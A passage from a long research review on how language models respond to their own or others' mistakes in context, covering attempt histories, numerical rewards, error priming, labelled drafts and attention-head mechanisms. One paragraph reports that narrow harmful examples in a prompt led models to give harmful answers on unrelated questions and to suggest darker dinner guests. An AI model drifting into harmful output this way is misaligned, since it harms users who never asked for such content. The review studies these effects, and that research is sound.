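| 150 | 7.23 | 0.010 |

By this measure, one success on Banking77 is worth more than 300 failures. The gap is larger on open-ended tasks because they have no fixed list of answers to rule out.

In practice the labels are not equally likely. If a model has narrowed the PIN question down to "change pin" and "get physical card", telling it that one of them is wrong leaves only the answer. The information in "wrong" is −log₂(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the rejected answer, so confident mistakes are the most informative. But even then, "wrong" may not be enough to identify the right answer. If the model gave one label a probability of 90% and divided the rest equally among the other 76, ruling out the first leaves 76 equally likely options. A correction or a good critique would supply the information needed to choose among them.

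This calculation helps explain why failures added so little on the datasets with many labels, but it can't be the whole explanation. On TREC, which has only six labels, a rejected answer is much more informative than on Banking77, yet Llama's accuracy still fell from 47.6% to 41.2% when the context included all attempts. The corrective prompts always included the true label, so missing information wasn't the problem there either. A learner that used the feedback properly could ignore uninformative failures and do as well as with the successes alone, so the losses must come from how the models process failed answers in their context.

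Monea and colleagues suggest that models may learn from mistakes only if they reason about them explicitly. The models in their experiments gave a label straight away, without first writing out what the earlier failures had in common.

### Scores for repeated attempts

Some later results are more encouraging. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had models attempt the same task many times, with all earlier attempts and their numerical scores in the context. In one task, GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers to make 24. The prompts either alternated between asking for a response unlike any earlier one and asking for the best response the model could produce based on the highest-scoring attempts, or let the model choose between the two. Song and colleagues report that responses improved as the context grew, that the method outperformed Self-Refine, which uses written feedback,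 and that performance dropped without the scores.

A numerical score can carry more information than "wrong" because it can show which of two failed attempts came closer. Song and colleagues see their results as evidence that models learn from failures as well as successes. But the context also contains the best attempts so far, so an improvement with all attempts included doesn't by itself show that the failures contributed.

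Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested the role of the scores more directly. Qwen-3.5-9B made repeated attempts at programming problems and simulated science experiments, with true scores, reversed scores, random scores or none. For the programming problems, the score was the proportion of tests that the code passed. Earlier attempts improved the model's performance by similar amounts in all four conditions. Even with reversed scores, which presented the worst attempts as the best, the model did much better than with no earlier attempts. On the programming problems, it did only slightly worse with reversed scores than with true ones.

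They then gave six models the same five attempts at each programming problem and changed only the scores. True scores beat no context, random scores and reversed scores in 14 of the 360 combinations of model and problem. In another 133, earlier attempts helped but true scores had no such advantage, and in the remaining 213 earlier attempts didn't help. The criterion is strict, because a tie counts as no benefit, and a model that solves a problem completely under every condition can't show an effect. Still, none of the three models that reasoned before answering (GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) met the criterion on more than four of the 60 problems. This is some evidence against the suggestion that reasoning is enough for a model to learn from labelled failures.

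Kwon and colleagues also measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B wrote a program with the same structure as one already in its context. They sampled 500 new answers for each condition, with ten earlier attempts in the context.

| What the context contained | Answers matching any earlier attempt | Answers matching the lowest-scoring attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| Earlier attempts without scores | 34.3% | 3.1% |
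| Earlier attempts with true scores | 30.5% | 2.5% |
| Earlier attempts, all scored 0 | about 27% | 2.3% |
| True scores and an instruction not to imitate failures | about 30% | 2.4% |

The first row shows how often the model produced these programs without seeing the attempts. Showing it the attempts roughly doubled the rate of matches, and for the worst attempt the rate more than quadrupled. Low scores removed only a small part of the increase, and the instruction not to imitate failures had almost no effect.

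These results are hard to reconcile with those of Song and colleagues, especially since both teams used the same simulated science experiments. The models may explain some of the difference, since Kwon and colleagues mainly used one with 9 billion parameters and didn't test very large ones. They also acknowledge that other prompts might make models respond more strongly to scores.

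## Do errors in the context make the model repeat them?

When Kwon and colleagues showed a model its earlier programs, it often wrote similar ones, even when the earlier programs had scored zero. Three other studies measure this kind of error priming more closely. They differ in two ways that matter when putting mistakes in a prompt: whether anything marks the error as wrong, and whether the error concerns the question the model must now answer.

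### Unmarked errors on the same question

Nam and colleagues inserted errors about the question being asked, without marking them as errors. Each error appeared either as the user's suggestion or in the assistant's earlier turns, sometimes several times. For mathematics and programming, the researchers ran each model repeatedly and inserted its most common mistake. If a model solved a mathematics problem every time, they inserted a random number.

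The mathematics test had 43 problems about the positions and intersections of shapes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | No error | Wrong answer in two earlier turns | Wrong answer suggested by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 |

Nam and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 37% after earlier wrong answers and 39% after a user's suggestion. These drops are relative to each model's starting accuracy. In percentage points, the averages are about 20 and 22. The drops varied widely among the three models. GPT-4.1 lost more than 60% of its accuracy in both cases, while Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the three, lost 6% after earlier wrong answers and 19% after a suggestion.

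In programming, accuracy fell by an average of 36% when the conversation contained five earlier turns with a wrong program, and by 45% when the user suggested one. For each model, the researchers chose 50 problems it had failed on its first try, so its starting accuracy was probably low and losing a few solutions would produce a large percentage drop. The inserted program was also a mistake the model tended to make anyway, so the result doesn't show how much a wrong program would lower a model's accuracy on problems it normally solves.

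A wrong answer in the context might lower accuracy simply by confusing the model, so lower accuracy alone doesn't prove that models repeat the error. To measure repetition, Nam and colleagues calculated the share of each model's wrong answers that matched the inserted one. They tested seven small models with public weights on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. They picked the inserted answer at random from the three wrong options, so a model that ignored it would still match it in about a third of its mistakes.

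After two earlier turns with the wrong answer, the share ranged from 45% to 87%, depending on the model. It rose for every model, to 65–94% after five turns and 75–99% after ten. The effect of a single suggestion from the user varied more between models. The share was 35%, hardly more than chance, for the smallest model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, but 89% for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion.

The measure excludes right answers, so a model that rarely errs could have a high share and still do well. How much accuracy fell depended heavily on the questions. With five incorrect turns in the context, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell only from 97.0% to 95.2%. On GPQA Diamond it fell from 40.9% to 15.2%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests copying. Within GPQA Diamond, though, a model's accuracy on a question without the error was only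 weakly related to its accuracy with the error, so being able to solve a question gave limited protection against the error.

Models can also copy correct answers. One programming problem asks whether three cards marked a, b and c can be put in order with at most one swap. Nam and colleagues supplied a working but unusual solution that lists the answer for each of the six possible arrangements. Sonnet 4.6 never wrote such a list in 50 attempts without seeing this solution, but did so in all 50 attempts after seeing it. Gemini 2.5 Pro never wrote one, with or without the example. The apparent tendency to repeat errors may therefore be part of a broader tendency to reuse whatever is in the context.

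This tendency isn't always a fault. Users who propose an answer are often right, and a model that gives any weight to their proposals will lose accuracy in a test where the proposals are always wrong. Testing whether an error still influences a model that has reason to reject it requires warning the model or having it find the error itself.

### Failed drafts on the same problem

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities. "Contextual drag" is the paper's term for the effect in which a failed attempt in the context makes similar errors more likely in a new attempt. All 11 models tested reason at length before answering, which one might expect to help them reject a bad draft.

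Eight open-weight models first attempted each problem without help. For each task, wrong solutions from the three best models then served as drafts for all eight, so a model might be given its own failed attempt or another model's. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems on which these three models had produced at least two right and two wrong solutions, which excluded problems that were too easy or too hard. Each model then attempted every remaining problem 16 times with no draft, 16 times with one wrong draft, and 16 times with two.

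The basic prompt doesn't reveal that the draft is wrong. It instructs the model to check the draft step by step, stop at the first fatal error and give a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect". If the draft is incorrect, the model must write a correct solution, which may reuse sound ideas from the draft. This resembles the editing task of Alazraki and colleagues, but Cheng and colleagues also measured how well the models did without seeing the draft, a comparison missing from the Alazraki study.

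On problems from four mathematics competitions, one wrong draft in the context lowered the accuracy of most open-weight models by roughly 10 to 20 points compared with no draft. The strongest proprietary models lost much less. GPT-5 lost about six points on two of the four sets and changed by about a point or less on the other two, while Gemini 3 Pro lost at most four points on any set. The proprietary models were tested only on mathematics, with just 60 problems left after selection. The scores listed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro are identical in six of twelve places, which may be a copying error.

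OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B lost the most accuracy in mathematics. Its average over the four sets fell from 50.7% without a draft to 17.5% with a wrong one. When Cheng and colleagues kept the same wrong drafts in the prompt but removed the instruction to check them, the model scored 40.1%. About two thirds of its loss therefore depended on the instruction as well as the draft. Checking a draft seems to distract some models but help others. For the Qwen3 and Nemotron models, removing the instruction made little difference in mathematics and lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond by a further 8 to 12 points.

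Adding more wrong drafts to the context generally lowered accuracy further, while correct drafts usually raised it substantially. When the context contained both, models could still do badly if most of the drafts were wrong.

These results are a problem for methods in which a model repeatedly revises its own work. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B solve problems over several rounds, each time with its previous attempt in the context, whether right or wrong, and its accuracy gradually declined. When they instead had the model make separate attempts and took the most common answer, accuracy rose with the number of attempts. GPT-OSS-20B was among the models most affected by wrong drafts, so other models might not decline in the same way.

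### How similar is the new attempt to the old one?

Cheng and colleagues measured how similar a model's answers were to the draft it was shown, because accuracy can't show whether the model followed the draft or became confused. They used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to make 24, using each number once. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation wherever two branches meet.

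The distance between two trees is the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other. A change adds, removes or relabels a node (a number or an operation). Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 4 and 6, and the draft is (6 + 2) × 4 − 1, which makes 31. The expression (6 + 2) × (4 − 1) makes 24 and is three changes away: removing the multiplication, turning the final subtraction into a multiplication, and adding a subtraction that joins 4 and 1. Another solution, (6 × 4) × (2 − 1), is five changes away.

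When the context included a wrong draft, the models wrote expressions that were closer to it on average than those they wrote without it. The difference remained when Cheng and colleagues removed the prompt's invitation to reuse sound ideas, and when they included two drafts and measured the distance to the closer one.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models follow the draft's faulty reasoning, not just its wording. Their evidence supports a somewhat narrower claim, because the trees represent the final expressions and not the reasoning that led to them. An average distance also can't distinguish many partial resemblances from a smaller number of exact copies. Similarity isn't necessarily harmful, since the closest solution in the example above is correct, and Cheng and colleagues warn that the distance doesn't measure performance.

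### Does a label protect the model?

The experiment with labelled drafts is the most relevant to users who intend to mark mistakes as mistakes. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompt so that it described the draft as "INCORRECT" several times, fixed the verdict in advance and told the model not to copy the final answer. They tested six open-weight models, two sizes each of GPT-OSS, Nemotron and Qwen3. The table shows the models' average scores in percent. In CRUXEval, the model must find an input that makes a short program produce a given output, and MMLU-Redux consists of general knowledge questions.

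| Task | No draft | Wrong draft, not labelled | Wrong draft, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (four sets) | 57.1 | 39.7 | 42.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 54.8 | 33.1 | 47.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 63.7 | 31.6 | 69.3 |
| CRUXEval | 69.1 | 51.2 | 59.4 |
| Game of 24 | 77.6 | 46.3 | 65.0 |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first and last columns and conclude that a label is not enough, which is true of every task except MMLU-Redux. Accuracy was lower with a labelled draft than with no draft in 42 of the 48 combinations of model and task. On the Game of 24, the new expressions also remained closer to the labelled draft than expressions written without one.

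But labeling an error does protect the model, though usually only in part. As the last two columns show, the label raised accuracy in 39 of the 48 combinations, often by a lot. It recovered about two thirds of the loss on GPQA Diamond and about 60% on the Game of 24.

In mathematics, the label helped some models and hurt another, which the average doesn't show. With the label, Nemotron-32B recovered from 61.6% to 70.7%, not far below the 76.1% it scored without a draft. Both Qwen3 models recovered about half of what they had lost. GPT-OSS-20B hardly changed, but GPT-OSS-120B fell from 46.8% with an unlabelled draft to 31.3% with a labelled one. Cheng and colleagues don't explain this drop. The prompt still included the instruction to check the draft, which had lowered the GPT-OSS models' accuracy before, so these models may have reacted to the instructions as a whole. Labelling the draft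 without asking the model to check it would be a cleaner test of the label.

The models may have improved on MMLU-Redux because its questions have four options, so ruling one out narrows the choice. Cheng and colleagues instead point out that these questions depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, so there is less reasoning for a draft to distort. Both explanations could be true. However, GPQA Diamond questions also have four options, so by the first explanation the labelled draft should have helped there too, yet the models still did worse on average than with no draft.

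### When the model finds the error itself

A model might be less likely to repeat an error if it has found the error itself. To test this, Cheng and colleagues selected the attempts with unlabelled drafts in which the model had given the verdict "Incorrect", and compared them with attempts on the same problems without a draft.

Both Nemotron models did better with the wrong draft than without it on all four mathematics sets. The smaller one averaged 71.4% with the draft and 62.3% without it. GPT-OSS-20B did worse with the draft, averaging 30.5% compared with 50.3% without it, even though the comparison included only drafts it had correctly rejected. Across all six models and eight tasks, accuracy was higher with the rejected draft in 21 of the 48 model-task combinations and lower in 27.

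Selecting attempts in which the model spots the error favours the attempts with drafts, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The model probably understands the problem well in those attempts, and the comparison attempts were not filtered this way. The Nemotron models' gains may therefore come partly from the selection. GPT-OSS-20B's losses are more convincing because they appeared despite this advantage.

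The Game of 24 differed from most other tasks. The six models averaged 76.3% after rejecting the draft and 77.6% on the same problems without one, so nearly all of the harm had disappeared. Their expressions generally still resembled the rejected drafts, so a model can apparently reuse parts of a failed attempt without repeating its error. This is plausible in this game because a sound part of a wrong expression, such as 6 + 2 in the example above, can also be part of a solution.

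These experiments come closer than any others here to testing whether a critique keeps a model from repeating an error. With a labelled draft, the model had to look for the error and so wrote something like its own critique, but it never received an accurate explanation of the error from someone else. Such an explanation would spare the model the search and could contain knowledge that the model lacks, but it is unknown whether it would also make the model less likely to repeat the draft's errors.

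### Earlier errors in a long task

In both of these studies, the error is an answer to the question the model is working on, so the model can repeat it directly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) examines errors in earlier steps of a long task, where copying an old answer doesn't help.

Each model received a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the right answers are 88 and then 57. The list remained in the context and the model didn't have to plan anything, so almost every model got the first turn right. Most models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

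A single error makes every later total wrong, so a model would look worse over time even if it made no more errors. To avoid this, Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the task went on.

The model's accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, without marking them as wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this second effect "self-conditioning" because the model's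 output depends on what appear to be its own past mistakes.

Increasing model size helped with long histories but not with errors in them. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose. Greater capability may not make a model less easily misled, because a larger model may also be better at picking up patterns in its context, including a pattern of wrong answers.

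Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With their "thinking" mode on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the share of errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting didn't remove it in the Gemma 3 models, but the two conditions differ in more than the amount of reasoning. Sinha and colleagues had to keep the Gemma models' earlier chains of thought in the context, because the models otherwise stopped writing them, and these chains contained inserted errors too. The Qwen3 models' earlier reasoning was not in the context, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers.

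This result seems to conflict with that of Cheng and colleagues, whose models also reasoned at length and included two from the Qwen3 family. Qwen3-32B's average score in competition mathematics fell from 52.1% to 36.2% when the prompt included an unlabelled wrong draft. A likely reason is that the Qwen3 models doing addition could ignore the old totals, whereas Cheng and colleagues gave the model a full solution to the current problem and usually asked it to examine that solution. Reasoning may protect a model mainly by letting it work without the faulty text. The tasks also differ greatly in difficulty, and a model that can add two numbers reliably has little need for an earlier answer.

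### Removing errors and training against them

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up a draft before the model used it. In the first, the model revised the draft and then solved the problem with the revised version in its context. In the second, it wrote a general strategy without seeing the draft, then used the strategy to pick out the draft's correct and useful steps. This filtering worked more reliably than revising, probably because the draft had not influenced the strategy. Filtering raised the six-model average from 33.1% to 54.4% on GPQA Diamond and from 46.3% to 77.7% on the Game of 24.

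Those scores are almost the same as the models achieved with no draft, so a user could get similar results with less computation by deleting the draft. Filtering sometimes did better. With it, Nemotron-32B reached 92.0% on one mathematics set, compared with 80.4% without a draft. But on CRUXEval, the average after filtering was still eight points below the score without a draft. Cheng and colleagues note that both methods rely on the model's own unreliable judgement of the draft and at least double the computation needed for an answer.

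Sinha and colleagues removed older turns from the conversation so that fewer of the model's past errors remained in its context, and the model stayed accurate for longer. Removing turns suits a running total, where the latest answer contains everything the next step needs, but not a task that depends on information from much earlier. Asking models to check their previous total at every turn worked less well. It helped the Gemma 3 models until the extra text filled their context, and it made almost no difference to the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made mistakes while checking.

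The other two teams also changed the models' weights. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh after rejecting a draft. With a wrong draft in its context, its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on one mathematics set but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on another, and the model became worse at using correct drafts. Nam and colleagues trained three small models on conversations that contained errors. When the context contained errors, these models were on average far more accurate than models with ordinary training, but they didn't necessarily get better at correcting their own mistakes over several attempts. The training helped them keep their original ability despite a bad context, but not solve problems they couldn't solve in the first place.

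### Errors in demonstrations about other questions

None of the three studies tested contrastive demonstrations, which label the error, include the right answer and concern a different question from the one the model must answer. Each of these features should weaken error priming. The most direct form of copying, which Nam and colleagues measured, is no use when the question is different. Labelling the error weakened priming in most of the tests by Cheng and colleagues, and the right answer gives the model something better to imitate.

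The model could still pick up a faulty method or a general habit of making mistakes. Sinha and colleagues showed that errors can spread to new steps of a task, at least in models that answer directly. But those errors were unmarked, appeared to be the model's own and belonged to one long series of identical steps. A prompt with eight labelled mistakes by another model, each followed by a correction, differs in all three respects.

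The results for contrastive demonstrations fit the view that priming is weaker there. When Alazraki and colleagues showed models labelled mistakes on other questions, scores on new problems rose slightly on average. If those mistakes did as much harm as a failed draft, scores should have fallen by many points. A benefit from the contrast could still hide some harm from the errors, but the averages suggest that any such harm is small compared with the effect of a failed attempt at the same problem.

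Monea and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of errors, because some of their prompts contained only labelled mistakes on other questions. Accuracy with those prompts was close to accuracy with no examples. The clearest harm came with the full history, where most of the context was failures, so labelled errors on other questions can do harm when there are very many of them.

Among reasoning models, the Qwen3 thinking models were unaffected by a history of wrong answers to earlier steps, which suggests that a few labelled mistakes about other questions would do them little harm. But those models ignored the old answers, and a contrastive demonstration is meant to make the model examine a mistake. If the prompt succeeds in this, the mistake might also have some influence on the model's answer.

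The distinction between the same question and a different one is also a matter of degree. Some methods retrieve mistakes made on problems similar to the new one, and the more similar the problems are, the more the mistake resembles a failed attempt at the new one.

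## Why would a model copy an error it has been told is wrong?

The experiments on error priming measured what models wrote, but the same output can have several causes. A model that repeats a faulty step may be copying text, continuing the kind of text it seems to be reading, or failing to act on the word "wrong". Some researchers have looked for these causes inside models by reading intermediate predictions or disabling parts of the network. They studied models with 20 billion parameters or fewer, and mostly used errors that weren't marked as wrong, so their results may not apply to labelled mistakes.

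### Heads that copy

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the information at each position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a type of head that continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text. If the text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later reaches "The cat" again, an induction head attends to the token that followed "cat" the first time and makes "sat" more likely. In general, after [A][B] … [A], it makes [B] more likely.

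Researchers can test what attention heads do by disabling them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses prompts in which a block of random tokens appears twice, so the model can predict the second block only by copying the first. Five induction heads accounted for 60.8% of this copying, and a larger group of heads around them accounted for nearly all of it. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences no better than chance without their induction heads.

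An induction head responds to a match with earlier text, and labelling that text as wrong doesn't remove the match. If the context contains the faulty cookie solution and the model has just written "400", such a head would promote "÷ 4", which followed "400" in that solution. Whether the model writes "÷ 4" also depends on what else affects that token.

A model can copy an idea without repeating the exact words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes attention heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts. In Llama-2-7B, disabling the token-copying heads didn't affect the model's (fairly low) accuracy at giving synonyms. The two kinds of heads were less clearly separated in other models, but the distinction suggests how a model could reproduce a mistake in new words.

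Literal copying probably isn't the main way demonstrations work, though. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the country's capital". They tested 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters on prompts with ten demonstrations. Disabling function vector heads lowered accuracy substantially. Disabling induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads lowered it little more than disabling random heads did, at least in models above a billion parameters. When the mistakes are in demonstrations about other questions, there is little text worth copying, so the representation of the task may matter more.

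### Where wrong labels take effect

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, traced the influence of wrong demonstrations through the layers of 11 models. The models classified texts from 14 datasets after seeing up to 40 demonstrations. The wrong demonstrations consistently gave each class another class's label, for example by marking every positive review negative and every negative review positive.

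GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 28 points less accurate when its 40 demonstrations had wrong labels than when they had correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it also became about twice as likely to choose the label that fitted the wrong scheme, so it was following the errors and not just getting confused.

To find out where in the model this happened, Halawi and colleagues used the "logit lens", a method that converts a model's internal state after any layer into token probabilities, as if processing had stopped there. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong demonstrations. In GPT-J, the two diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy tended to rise with correct demonstrations and fall with wrong ones. They call the decline "overthinking", because stopping early would have given a better answer.

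They then disabled parts of the later layers in three models. The table shows average accuracy in percent, adjusted for each model's general preference for some labels over others.

| Model | Wrong labels, whole model | Wrong labels, no late attention heads | Wrong labels, no late feed-forward networks | Correct labels, whole model | Correct labels, no late attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
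| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 61.7 | 60.9 |

In GPT-J, disabling the late attention heads recovered about 10 of the 28 points and barely hurt performance when the labels were correct. In GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, disabling them didn't help. These results are good evidence that late attention heads cause the decline in GPT-J, but much weaker evidence that they do so in general.

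Halawi and colleagues also identified individual attention heads that help copy wrong labels. They used a toy task in which the model sorts words into plants, sports and animals. In one prompt, vegetables such as tomato, garlic and kale were labelled "sport". When the model reached "beet", certain heads attended to those earlier labels and made "sport" more likely. Disabling the five strongest of these "false induction heads" in GPT-J closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with wrong ones, averaged over the 14 real datasets. Disabling five random heads barely helped. This is causal evidence that a few heads help copy errors, but most of the gap remains unexplained. When only half the labels were wrong, which is closer to a realistic prompt, the gap was smaller and disabling the same heads closed only about 15% of it.

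GPT-J may not have been making a mistake, since someone who reads 40 reviews with reversed labels might conclude that the user wants reversed labels. To check whether the model had simply learned a new code, Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", following Wei and colleagues (2023), who had studied labels unrelated to the task. Stopping early then gave no better than random accuracy, though it had beaten chance with the real words. This suggests that the middle layers were using the ordinary meaning of the labels, but it doesn't settle whether the later layers were corrupting a good answer or producing the reversed labels that the prompt called for.

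### Learning the rule behind an error

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studies errors that follow a rule. Its prompts contain sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then ask for 3 + 3. A model that continues the pattern answers 7. In the main test, a model can't succeed by copying an earlier answer, because the new answer never appears in the examples.

All six models that Ye and colleagues tested learned the rule to some extent, and Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect after eight examples. In Gemma-2 9B, the researchers found six late heads that carried out the "add one" step. When they replaced these heads' output with the same heads' output from a prompt with correct sums, accuracy on the altered task fell from 86% to 0%, and the model answered every sum correctly. It could still compute 3 + 3 = 6, and the six heads had been adding one to the result.

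Ye and colleagues hypothesize that the model computes its own answer to each example, and that some attention heads detect when the given answer differs. A contrastive demonstration would need this kind of comparison to be useful, but here it led the model to repeat the error. Nobody has shown that the words "wrong answer" would make the same heads steer the model away from the error, though the experiment would be fairly simple.

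### Guessing who wrote the text

"Add one" is a guess about what produced the examples, and we can describe in-context learning in general the same way. Training text comes from many sources, some careful and some careless. A model that predicts text well will behave as if it had worked out which kind of source the text came from, even if it never calculates this explicitly.

A small example with invented numbers shows what this means for errors. Suppose there are only two sources. A careful one gets 5% of its answers wrong, a careless one gets 50% wrong, and at first the careless source has a probability of 10%. By Bayes' rule, after *n* wrong answers in a row its probability is

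0.1 × 0.5ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.05ⁿ).

| Unmarked errors so far | Probability of the careless source | Predicted chance that the next answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 53% | 29% |
| 2 | 92% | 46% |
| 3 | 99% | 50% |

Each error multiplies the odds that the source is careless by 10 (0.5/0.05). A right answer multiplies them by about 0.53 (0.5/0.95), so it takes nearly four right answers to cancel one error. A model that continued the text faithfully would therefore make mistakes even on questions it could answer correctly.

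A reliable label reverses the effect. An author who writes "Wrong answer" above a wrong solution has judged it correctly, which is evidence of a careful source, just as a right answer would be. If a careful source judges correctly 95% of the time and a careless one 50%, one such demonstration lowers the probability that the source is careless from 10% to 5.5%, and three lower it to 1.6%.

This works only if the error and the next answer come from different sources. In a contrastive demonstration, the writer presents someone else's mistake and then gives the correct solution. In an attempt history, the assistant that made the error also writes the next answer, so correctly labeling the error as wrong confirms that this assistant makes errors. The account therefore predicts that labels protect against copying much better in demonstrations than in attempt histories. That fits the poor results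 of Monea and colleagues, who kept a model's own rejected answers in its context, although labels that gave little information about the right answer could also explain those results.

The evidence for this account comes from behaviour and does not identify a part of the model that represents how reliable the source is. A general shift towards carelessness would explain why errors spread to new steps in the running totals of Sinha and colleagues, who suggest that the model drifts "toward a personality that makes errors". One reason they give for the Qwen3 thinking models' resistance is that reinforcement learning may have trained them to succeed at the task more than to continue the text. Cheng and colleagues similarly suspect that models learn to rely on coherent context during training on well-structured text, which would explain why correct drafts help so much and wrong ones hurt.

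### Does it matter whether the labels are right?

Min and colleagues found that random labels in demonstrations barely lowered accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-J's 28-point loss. The discrepancy arises partly because models differ in how much they depend on correct labels. Halawi and colleagues point out that GPT-J depended heavily on them in Min and colleagues' own results.

Random labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 15 points, about half as much as consistently wrong ones. This makes sense if the model is inferring the task from the demonstrations. With two classes, a random label is as likely to support the ordinary rule as the reversed one, so on average the labels cancel out and the model falls back on what it learned in training. Reversed labels all support the reversed rule, so each one adds to the evidence for it. On most datasets, the harm from wrong labels did grow with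 the number of demonstrations.

If models infer what kind of source wrote the examples, as well as what the task is, bad examples on one narrow subject could affect answers on others. In 2025, researchers reported that harmful answers of one narrow type in the prompt led to harmful answers on unrelated questions. *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (2026) found that numbers in the context could change the guests a model suggested for a dinner party. Claude Sonnet 4.6's suggestions became clearly darker, Opus 4.6's shifted towards authoritarian and morally complex figures, and Haiku 4.5's didn't change. A number can't be copied into a guest list, so the effect must involve something broader than copying. But the numbers weren't mistakes, and the paper also found that models imitated the format of the examples regardless of their meaning.

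### Naming the thing to avoid

Labelling an answer "Wrong answer" amounts to telling the model not to repeat it, but the prompt still has to include that answer. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this kind of negative instruction on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,500 prompts that call for one word and forbid it. For example, one prompt asks for the capital of France and forbids the word "Paris". The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when its probability without the ban was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was 80% or more.

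The ban still lowered the probability of likely words by about 56 percentage points on average, combining Rana's figures for successes and failures. For unlikely words, it made almost no difference on average. Their probability fell slightly in 942 prompts, but rose by an average of 41 points in the 62 where the model used the word anyway.

Over the whole set, the ban made the forbidden word more likely in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, about 410 prompts in all. Rana concludes that naming a word can prime it, but that most failures occur because the ban never takes full effect in the last layers. There, the feed-forward networks pushed towards the word more strongly in failures than in successes, and attention pushed against it less. The model attended more to the word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this imbalance can't explain why some prompts failed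 and others succeeded.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a more general rebound. They gave nine open models the instruction "do not mention X", followed by filler text of varying length. The forbidden word was usually more likely soon after the instruction than after very long filler, though GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such effect. This main comparison doesn't include a prompt without the instruction, so it doesn't show that the instruction made the word more likely. When they disabled individual attention heads, they found that 27% had been promoting the forbidden word and 30% had been suppressing it.

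Software can also enforce a ban outside the prompt. In one condition of *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of models playing the word game Taboo, software blocks the forbidden words as the model writes. It can't block a faulty method of reasoning this way, because the method has no fixed wording.

If labelled mistakes work like Rana's forbidden words, a label should considerably reduce a model's habitual errors but not eliminate them. Showing errors the model would hardly ever make has little benefit and carries a small risk of introducing them. The comparison is loose, because Rana's forbidden words were the correct answers and the prompt, unlike a contrastive demonstration, included no alternative.

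### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations make different predictions. If models copy, they should repeat the particular error in the prompt, mostly on similar questions, and it shouldn't matter who made it. If they infer a careless source, they should also make new kinds of error on dissimilar questions, and a few correct answers should reduce the harm. If they handle negation poorly, labeling an error as wrong should fail most often when the model was already likely to make it.

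No single explanation fits all the results. Nam and colleagues found that most wrong answers to multiple-choice questions matched the inserted one, which looks like copying or accepting the answer as true. Sinha and colleagues found errors in new steps, which looks more like inference. A useful experiment would attribute the same labelled mistake to either the assistant or a student. Copying predicts no difference, whereas an explanation based on the mistake's source predicts more harm when the mistake is the assistant's.

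### Why might mistakes help?

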